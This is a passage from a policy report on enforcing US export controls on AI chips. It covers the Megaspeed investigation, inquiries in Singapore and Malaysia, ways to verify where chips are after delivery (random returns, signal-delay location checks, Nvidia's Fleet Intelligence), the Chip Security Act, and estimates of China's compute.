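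| Customs records | US customs for American exports, foreign customs for the rest | Routes, quantities, declared values | Smugglers misdescribe goods |
| Company registers | US states and foreign governments | Directors, shareholders, addresses | Nominees can hide the people in control |
| Satellite images | US intelligence agencies and private firms | Buildings, cooling equipment, power supply | No view of the chips or of who uses them |
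| Sales records | Nvidia, AMD, server builders, distributors | First buyers, serial numbers | Each company sees only its own sales |
| Informants | BIS, FBI, foreign police | Where goods are now, and who gave the orders | Motives vary, and tips arrive by chance |

Payments often reveal a false buyer. In the Earthmade and ALX cases, money came from companies that had no obvious reason to pay for the goods. US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN. Since late 2023, FinCEN and BIS have asked banks to label reports about export control evasion with the same search term so that analysts can find them.

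Customs records work best for goods exported from the United States, because the exporter files an electronic declaration that BIS can compare with its licenses. A server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia has no US declaration, so US analysts need data from abroad.

Journalists have no power to demand records, but they have used foreign trade data well. Bloomberg used trade records to find a gap of about 50,000 Megaspeed chips. The records included sales through hardware partners that Nvidia's count had missed. According to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*, Nvidia had told the US government that the hardware was where it was supposed to be. It later said it had inspected additional warehouses containing the missing chips but would not say how many it found.

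Megaspeed also shows how company registers can mislead. Alice Huang, a former executive, was a director of the company only from March to November 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Yet US agents interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025, and Singapore's government has described her as one of the company's key controllers.

Analysts can use satellite images to check a company's claim about a large site. A site running 50,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts, so they can look for a substation and cooling equipment of that size. Images are less useful for checking a company like Megaspeed, whose Malaysian subsidiary is a tenant in other firms' data centers, because they don't show how the tenants divide the power.

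### From a lead to a listing or a trial

Investigators usually begin by comparing a lead with shipping and licensing data, then ask the supplier for its sales records. They may also request an end-use check, in which officials visit to confirm that an exported good is at the declared location and is being used as declared. If the good is abroad, they need the host government's consent. If the evidence supports the suspicion, BIS can warn suppliers by letter, seek a civil penalty or propose adding the company to the Entity List, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

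The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to a BIS notice in the Federal Register (2024). Commerce chairs the committee, which adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. Under its published procedure, a department that loses a vote can appeal to more senior officials and ultimately to the president.

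The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (Federal Register (2025)). It can rely on classified information, which the company has no right to see. The public notice may give only a brief reason, but the company can ask the committee in writing to reconsider.

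Prosecutors must instead prove a specific crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the defense can challenge their evidence. If the National Security Agency intercepted a call in which a trader said that 200 servers had reached Shenzhen, the committee could treat the call as one of its articulable facts. In court, the trader's lawyers would ask who recorded the call and how, and China could learn from the answer which phones the United States monitors.

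The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 offers a partial solution. It allows a judge to let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can still mount a fair defense. If the judge refuses, the government may have to reveal the document or give up the evidence, and sometimes the charge. Investigators therefore try to prove the same fact with evidence they can show a jury, such as a bank record or a photograph.

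Listing and prosecution can also interfere with each other. A listing cuts off supplies quickly, but it also warns the suspect, who can then destroy records and avoid arrest. Prosecutors may therefore prefer to delay a listing, but the suspect can keep buying chips in the meantime.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after monitoring for possible chip diversion revealed suspicious activity. Commerce and the Justice Department described the investigation in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but the departments did not say why. BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers the same month, and the Justice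 Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against the company.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Serving Chinese customers from Southeast Asia, as Megaspeed reportedly did with Alibaba, was not in itself illegal. Investigators wanted to know whether some of the chips had gone on to China.

Nvidia's ban doesn't seem to have ended Megaspeed's supply. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 approvals, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban. He also asked whether the ban had covered its subsidiaries. Business Today lends his claim some support, reporting that Malaysian trade records from November 2025 showed imports of at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors, worth about $787 million. The first GB300 systems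 reached customers only in July 2025, so these imports probably came after the ban. They may have filled earlier orders, or a server builder may have supplied them without consulting Nvidia's list.

In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS investigators to ask for a meeting. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorized the contact, according to a New York Times report relayed by NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. The investigators refused, and Kessler told them to follow the rules. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* adds that some of them worried because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the inquiry. Nvidia said it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance.

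According to Business Today, staff then had to clear every request involving Nvidia with Kessler and could not mention Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in external communications. If so, these restrictions would have made it hard to question server builders or foreign officials. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work.

A pause can be routine, since two teams questioning the same witnesses may damage a prosecution. Officials told the New York Times that this handover was unusual, but the reported sequence of events does not show that Nvidia caused it or received favorable treatment. The handover left Megaspeed free of charges and government restrictions for about another year.

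### Who held up the listing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay, saying other agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*). RedState reports that he counted four agencies in favor. If at least three of them sat on the review committee, they could have outvoted Commerce, but no public account describes a vote. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, and those powers may have been enough to delay the listing.

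Axios, citing unnamed sources, gave the most detailed account of the dispute. White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick since autumn 2025, and he resisted for fear of raising trade tensions with China, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Axios also reported that President Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*). Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at a White House meeting, but did not immediately answer the other claims.

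The list is better evidence than the anonymous accounts. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce added nobody to it between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision 13 months later. Reuters had reported in June that the government was also holding off on listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Such a long freeze across unrelated companies suggests a policy of avoiding friction with Beijing more than doubts about one case.

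BIS staff may also have had limited access to other agencies. In August 2025, Reuters' sources said staff had trouble getting approval from Kessler's office to attend meetings with other agencies, and that Kessler had urged them to limit contact with companies (Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025)). BIS said he was "restoring integrity". Limiting contact with industry can protect an inquiry from lobbying, but industry is also a source of sales records and tips.

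The case drew wide attention because US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of working with Chinese intelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, CNN reported that intercepts had led Secretary of State Marco Rubio to circulate a classified memo, but that officials disagreed about whether China had recruited her. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy. Two sources told Reuters she was probably an asset who shared information, not a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the allegations or reach her for comment (HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*). China calls the accusations groundless.

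Her reported relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, raised the question of whether Nvidia had treated Megaspeed leniently, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation. Nvidia said Teter knew nothing of the relationship when he contacted Kessler. The espionage allegation, even if true, doesn't show that any chips reached China.

### What the November listing covers

BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing products. The Straits Times identifies the six as Megaspeed's parent company Swiftdata, four subsidiaries, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. The committee had only to find a risk, so it did not matter that a financial link would not prove smuggling in court.

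McGuire objected that BIS had left out a footnote that normally extends a listing to foreign-made goods containing US technology. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that existing rules already cover all AI chips shipped abroad, so supplying any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is unlawful wherever it was made. That reply concerns chips, so it doesn't settle whether Megaspeed can still buy foreign-made network or cooling equipment.

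Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. Democratic lawmakers are investigating what influence Nvidia had on the Commerce inquiry.

### Singapore: two inquiries, little shared evidence

In February 2025, Singapore's police started their own investigation of Megaspeed and other companies that had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere other than the declared destination. An anonymous tip-off, not a US request, prompted the investigation, and officers raided 22 locations that month, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. In March, Home Affairs Minister K Shanmugam said Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

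The Americans had been investigating Megaspeed since the previous year. *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Singapore says it learned of their interest only on 24 June 2025, the day of the joint visit. The two governments had therefore been looking into the same company for about four months without Singapore knowing it.

The police interviewed Alice Huang that day and took her passport. They also sought records from Super Micro, which gave them "limited cooperation". They repeatedly asked American officials for help getting more, but Singapore says it received little help. In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that she had committed offences over inaccurate declarations. They warned her for playing down her role in the company, returned her passport, and barred her from coming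 back. She left the same day. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

Washington may have had a reason to hold back. US prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro in March 2026, and were presumably investigating them while Singapore was asking for the company's records. Neither government has given this explanation. In April 2026, Shanmugam told parliament that the United States had not shared information about any Singaporean involvement in the case (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026).

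Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so its police have to find a breach of local law, such as lying to a supplier about the end user. It charged four individuals and companies over server purchases between February 2025 and July 2026. To prove such a lie, the police need the supplier's records and evidence of where the servers ended up, and both are often abroad.

### Malaysia's new disclosure rules

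Malaysia's position changed several times in November 2026. On the 10th, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because his government had no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Two days later he said that if the company had bought chips for its own data centers, he could not see what law would apply (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). His ministry then said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country and denied having cleared the company (*Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, The Straits Times). By the 18th, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix.

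Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also said that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. That seems to conflict with Shanmugam's 2025 statement that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information, unless Singapore's police had asked Malaysia's police informally.

Johari wants the Americans to name the exporters and produce the shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. The demand is reasonable because he may have to defend a case in court, but Washington may be unwilling to share the original lead if it came from an intercept. Malaysian customs would also be better placed than American officials to find an export manifest.

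Data centers will have to disclose their electricity use, their operators and how many AI chips they import. The requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, and the ministry will collect customer information over time, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers when Johari answered questions about the plan. Many operators have promised their clients confidentiality, and those that provide only space and power may not know who uses the chips. The government expects to bring a data center bill to parliament in 2027.

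An import count shows how many chips arrived, but to know how many stayed, officials would need to match serial numbers against later inspections and export permits. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) notes that Johari did not say whether operators must report serial numbers. It also quotes Tom's Hardware, which calls it "virtually impossible" to work out a site's chip count from electricity use alone. A large mismatch between imports and electricity use would still be a useful lead. Five thousand H100s at full load need about 7 megawatts, so if a site that imported them draws only 1 megawatt, an inspector should find out whether they are idle, still in boxes or gone.

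Malaysia acted faster once the United States had published names. It told data center operators not to host the seven listed firms, lease space to them or provide them with services (The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026)). This goes further than the Entity List, which restricts supplying goods and technology but not leasing space.

Taiwan needs American evidence less because companies there build and sell many of the servers. Its prosecutors could charge nine people over the B300 shipments using records and witnesses within their reach. Taiwan also has its own list of restricted buyers and added Huawei and SMIC to it in June 2025, so its interests overlap with American interests more than Singapore's or Malaysia's do.

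### False alarms

Diversion is rare enough that even a good warning sign will mostly flag honest buyers. Suppose a region has 1,000 buyers of AI chips and 20 of them divert chips. A test that flags 80 percent of the diverters and only 5 percent of the honest buyers will flag 16 diverters and 49 honest buyers, so about three-quarters of its alarms are false.

Requiring a second, independent sign with the same accuracy would flag about 13 of the 20 smugglers and two innocent buyers, but miss the other seven smugglers. Signs are also seldom independent. A young cloud company with a Chinese founder, a Hong Kong bank account and a sudden need for chips shows several of them at once, and may simply be renting computers to Chinese customers.

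Early suspicion of Singapore relied partly on the large share of Nvidia's sales billed there, an ambiguous sign of diversion. Nvidia said many customers billed there were buying products for the United States and other Western countries (Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025)).

Mistakes can be costly for bystanders. YTL Power, whose data centers are Nvidia partners, lost 5.5 billion ringgit in market value in a few days as investors guessed how much business it did with Megaspeed. The listing may also contain an error. Malaysia says only two of the three companies BIS listed as Malaysian are, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The third may be PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" denotes an Indonesian limited company.

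BIS does correct the list. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* reports that it once removed a Chinese company and six aliases of another, after reviewing how the aliases were related to the listed firm. But removal must be unanimous, so a single department can keep a company on the list after the others have decided to remove it.

### What the target learns

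Investigators reveal an investigation to someone at almost every step. When BIS asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, Nvidia learned whom the government suspected, and when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Megaspeed presumably noticed. After the visit in June 2025, Megaspeed could no longer doubt that it was under investigation. None of the six other people Singapore is investigating has been in the country since its inquiry began.

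Smugglers also learn from successful cases what investigators look for. The people who allegedly set up dummy servers for the Super Micro inspections copied the labels and serial number stickers because they expected someone to check them. BIS has the same problem with the red flags it publishes. Sellers need the list to know which warning signs to look for, but smugglers can read it too and give a new front company a website and an office address.

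BIS can keep some signs of diversion out of public view by sending them only to the suppliers that need them, as it does in its letters about particular buyers. It could also choose some inspection sites at random, so that a visit alone wouldn't reveal whom the government suspects or which source led it there.

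## Checking where chips are after delivery

An inspector can detect diversion by establishing that chips are missing from where they should be, without having to find them in China, where American officials have almost no access. Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to do this that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could start using within about a year. The table gives their ratings for intrusiveness and effectiveness, along with the costs and weaknesses they describe.

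| Method | Intrusiveness | Effectiveness | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Not invasive | Low | Low, since software can do much of the review | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Invasive | High | High, mainly for labor | Staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | Medium | Lower than a visit | Fake video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively invasive | Medium | Lower than a visit | Fake video |
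| Return of randomly chosen chips | Relatively invasive | High | Secure storage and trained staff at US offices abroad | Depends on a registry |
| Signal delay | Not invasive | High | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Blind until the chips are running |

Avellar and Grunewald call a method effective if it makes evasion more expensive, even when a determined smuggler could still get around it. The last two methods are new to export enforcement, so their high ratings are predictions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of opponent: commercial firms, well-resourced private groups and states. Ansari proposes hardware that reveals tampering as the standard, since nobody can make tamper-proof hardware. A method might therefore deserve a high rating against an opportunistic reseller and a much lower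 one against a government.

### Documents, visits and cameras

An auditor traces documents by picking a sample of chips and comparing the license, invoice and export declaration with the carrier's tracking data and the buyer's warehouse log. If 500 chips cleared customs and the log lists 450, the buyer has to explain the other 50. The low rating seems reasonable, since most known smuggling schemes relied on false paperwork.

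Before an on-site inspection, the company sends a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then choose chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the list. After the allegedly staged Super Micro inspections, Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to check the staff's identities, examine the stickers for tampering and confirm that the equipment works.

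The strongest test is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. The high rating for visits therefore seems justified only if inspectors insist on switching the machines on.

BIS has too few officers abroad to visit many data centers, so checking chips by video is an attractive alternative. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already watches nuclear material with cameras in housings designed to reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq once monitored missile test stands with remotely controlled cameras. For chips, an auditor could install fixed cameras in a data center or direct an employee who carries a camera through the building.

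AI-generated video is the obvious threat to both. An auditor can make deception harder with unpredictable requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a newly issued code. Avellar and Grunewald also propose having cameras sign their footage with a key stored in the hardware, and placing each fixed camera in view of another. These precautions help show that the video is live and comes from the right camera, but not that the servers on screen are genuine, so the medium rating seems fair.

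The IAEA's history also shows the risk of relying on visits. Its early inspections focused on facilities that governments had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began using a much broader range of information about each country.

### Returning randomly chosen chips

Inspectors can also ask owners to send chips in. Under the proposal, BIS would draw serial numbers at random and give each chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check it and send it back. The short deadline makes it difficult to retrieve a chip from China in time, and using an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL makes it harder to send one from the wrong country.

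The number of requests needed depends on how many chips are missing:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of random checks)

If 1 percent of the chips in a large fleet are missing, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 299 checks all find nothing wrong is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent, so 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. For the same 95 percent chance, the inspector needs 59 checks if 5 percent are missing and about 3,000 if only 0.1 percent are missing.

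The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. It is 299 for 100,000 chips or 10 million, and about 258 for 1,000. But even if the checks find nothing wrong, many chips could have been smuggled out of a large fleet. One percent of a million chips is 10,000, more than Hsu agreed to buy from Lenovo.

Checking randomly chosen chips can be more likely to reveal missing ones than visiting randomly chosen data centers. Suppose 200 data centers hold 5,000 chips each, and two of them have sold all of theirs. One percent of the chips are missing, so an inspector who asks to check 299 chips at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. An inspector who visits ten data centers at random has about a 10 percent chance of reaching one that sold its chips.

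Avellar and Grunewald don't expect returns to burden honest owners much, because data centers replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, equivalent to nine in a fleet of 2,000. BIS could also lend owners a replacement while it has their chip. The burden may be greater for newer machines such as Nvidia's GB200 racks, where several processors share one board, so an owner may have to send the whole board to return one chip.

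The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. To limit the cost, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could make returns a condition of the licenses it now requires for many buyers there, but it would have less leverage over chips that buyers obtained earlier without a license.

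### Why sampling needs a registry

To select chips for return, BIS needs a list of serial numbers that shows who owns each chip and where it should be. Without serial numbers, a company could also show inspectors the same 1,000 chips at two sites.

BIS's existing records don't show how many chips a company has now. License applications and export filings show only how many it has received over time, and the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS does require logs and semi-annual reports from Data Center Validated End Users, foreign data centers that it has approved in advance to receive chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that requirement to others.

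A central registry would also let BIS compare reports from different companies. If a distributor reports selling 800 chips to a Malaysian reseller and the reseller registers 500, BIS knows which 300 serial numbers to ask about. But the registry would have to track resales between foreign companies, and BIS can't count on every reseller and government to cooperate.

Mistakes in the registry would look like smuggling. If owners don't report replacements, and the supercomputing center's replacement rate is typical, about 0.45 percent of the entries will be wrong after a year. A sample of 299 entries would then include one or two wrong ones on average, even if nobody had smuggled anything. A missing chip is therefore a reason to investigate, and any penalty should depend on what the investigation finds.

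### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification by signal delay relies on the fact that a message cannot travel faster than light. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, times how long a chip takes to answer. The process has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the reply.
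3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and the new number rules out a recording.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so the conversion is:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, and the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

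A fast reply to a landmark confirms that a chip is nearby. For example, Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China. A slow reply is much less informative. A 40-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one across the strait in Johor with a poor connection, so the method can't prove that a chip has reached China.

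Checking a chip's location by timing its replies works less well close to a border. If a data center is 100 km from China and has a landmark server next door, the reply must arrive within 1 millisecond to rule out a location across the border. That limit assumes signals travel at 200 km per millisecond, but radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so the designers also need a safety margin. At the radio speed, a 10-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

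According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version of the method has already worked on Nvidia's H100. This is good evidence that existing hardware can support it, but a prototype can't show how often it would raise false alarms across thousands of data centers. Spread over a million chips, the landmark network would cost an estimated $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year, a negligible share of a chip's price.

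However, this method leaves chips unchecked for long periods. A chip can't reply while it is in a box, so a smuggler can divert it during shipping or from a warehouse without changing any measurement. It also can't reply once someone in China runs it on a closed network. The landmark then receives no signal, which is useful only if a registry shows that a reply is overdue. BIS could shorten these periods by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply after delivery.

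An operator could also delay the replies to obscure where a chip is, or use unusually fast connections to mislead a system that expects ordinary internet speeds. Anyone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements, and a stolen key would let another machine answer in the chip's place. Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering each chip at a specific site and placing many landmarks near high-risk countries. These measures should stop most traders, but a state intelligence service may be able to overcome them.

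Combining landmark checks with random checks greatly reduces the number of chips that must be randomly checked. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chips, of which 100 have been smuggled to China. Random checks of the whole fleet would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Now suppose 2,000 chips don't reply to the landmarks, most of them because they are under repair or switched off, and that these include all 100 smuggled ones. Smuggled chips make up 5 percent of this group, so 59 random return requests within it would give the same 95 percent chance.

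### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring the temperature, power use and faults of chips in data centers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign chip-rental companies would have to use the tool to show where their chips are. It said it would also continue to check some customers' sites in person after delivery.

The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with the trade it is meant to monitor, since Megaspeed alone had imported more. The requirement also doesn't mention resellers, where much diversion begins. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or the penalty for ignoring it.

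The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server, which sends data to a service run by Nvidia. According to Nvidia's technical description, the service uses signed evidence from the chip to check daily that the chip is authentic and that nobody has altered its configuration. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it doesn't cover the H100 or H200, even though researchers tested delay-based verification on an H100.

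How the software establishes location is less clear. The technical description mentions grouping servers by the site where the customer enrolled them, which by itself shows only where the customer says they are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses server data and communication delays. Avellar and Grunewald likewise say Nvidia is developing a delay-based system that uses Nvidia's own servers and would reportedly debut on Blackwell chips. A timed reply would be much better evidence than an enrolled address, but Nvidia would still be running the landmark servers used to check its own customers.

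### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to ensure exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism". The bill's wording has become more flexible. An August version submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version would instead require reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable".

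Commerce could choose how to achieve this. Under the committee's version, any one of the options would be enough, and these include signal-based location checks, company attestations and periodic on-site audits. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the committee approved the bill 42 to 0. The bill does not require tracking technology or remote shutdown. Existing security practices can count as a mechanism, and Commerce can waive parts of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

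Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million on the committee's version through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" because an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, so audits need to be random or at very short notice. Rehman, who has no legal background, also thinks the deadlines are too long. The bill does not prevent Commerce from ordering random audits or acting sooner, but it does not require either.

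The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia representatives telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this", in an interview with MIT Technology Review relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later weakens the argument that location checks are infeasible, but not the argument that they are untested on a large scale.

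In early December 2026 the bill was awaiting passage in the same defense package as the AI OVERWATCH Act. Eastland reports that it had changed little and would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If it becomes law that month, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Privacy, security and customer trust

A location check needs very little information about a customer. The landmark records which chip replied and how long the reply took, but it doesn't receive the customer's data or models. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily each chip is used, which could reveal when a company is training a new model. Nvidia could address this privacy concern by offering a separate location check that doesn't collect performance data.

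Security is a harder objection to answer, because any program that connects a data center to an outside service gives attackers another possible way in. Nvidia replies that the agent can read data but cannot change the machine, and that customers can inspect its source code. This should reassure customers about the agent, but they still have to trust the service that receives the data and any firmware update that a delay-based system requires.

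Many customers also fear that a manufacturer able to locate a chip could turn it off. An attacker who gained control of a remote off switch could shut down legitimate users' computers, such as a hospital's. Locating a chip doesn't require an off switch, and TechSpot reports that Nvidia's software cannot disable chips or alter their behavior. But customers may reasonably worry that the US government will demand more than location checks once chips are connected to the manufacturer.

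In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, later that year, it said its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. That is consistent with Fleet Intelligence, which is software that the customer installs. Chinese officials will find the statement less convincing if American law requires exported chips to have a security mechanism.

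Buyers elsewhere may accept the checks if they get something in return. The original US House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), argued that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that customers who had already passed background checks faced another layer of compliance, but said his company would adopt the software if it helped them get approved. Only BIS can offer that exchange, because Nvidia can require the software but can't issue the license.

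## Judging whether the controls achieve their aim

Export controls on AI chips could reduce the number of chips reaching China, the compute available to Chinese companies, the capability of Chinese models, and the military use of AI. Each effect needs its own evidence, because one doesn't guarantee the next. For example, if Chinese companies import fewer chips but rent more abroad, their total compute may not fall.

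### Fewer chips

The number of chips can be a misleading measure. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026), Chinese customers legally bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s in the year before BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, and about 1.5 million H20s in the year and a half after. But the H20 is so slow that those 1.5 million chips equal only about 224,000 H100e, compared with 155,000 for the earlier chips. In both periods, these purchases added 12,000 to 13,000 H100e a month. Worldwide sales of compute, meanwhile, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

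Shipments also depend on what Beijing allows in. In January 2026, China gave ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek preliminary approval to import H200s but had not settled the conditions. Freifeld, Cherney and Mo (2026), in *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales*, reported in March that Beijing's hesitation had been the main barrier and that Nvidia now had Chinese approval for many customers. Yet no chips had arrived by mid-May. According to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), one source told Reuters that Chinese buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of a change on the American side that the source could not identify.

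China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that Chinese officials reportedly fear hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s, because those chips pass through the United States so that Washington can collect its 25 percent.

The first H200s reached China in August under case-by-case import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. That condition may help explain why about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November. It also suggests that Beijing objects less to Chinese companies using American chips than to data centers in China depending on them.

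The small number of H200s in China in 2026 is poor evidence that American controls work, because Beijing kept out most of the chips that BIS had approved.

### Less total compute

ChinaTalk's estimate covers all four sources of China's compute. The first two columns of figures in this table are ChinaTalk's. The last column adds Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output and an approximate figure for Nvidia's licensed sales.

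| Source | H100e, mostly to the end of 2025 | 90% range | Known additions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | About 100,000, in the quarter to 25 October |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Unknown |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 880,000 from Huawei, full-year forecast |
| **Total in China** | **1.8 million** | | |
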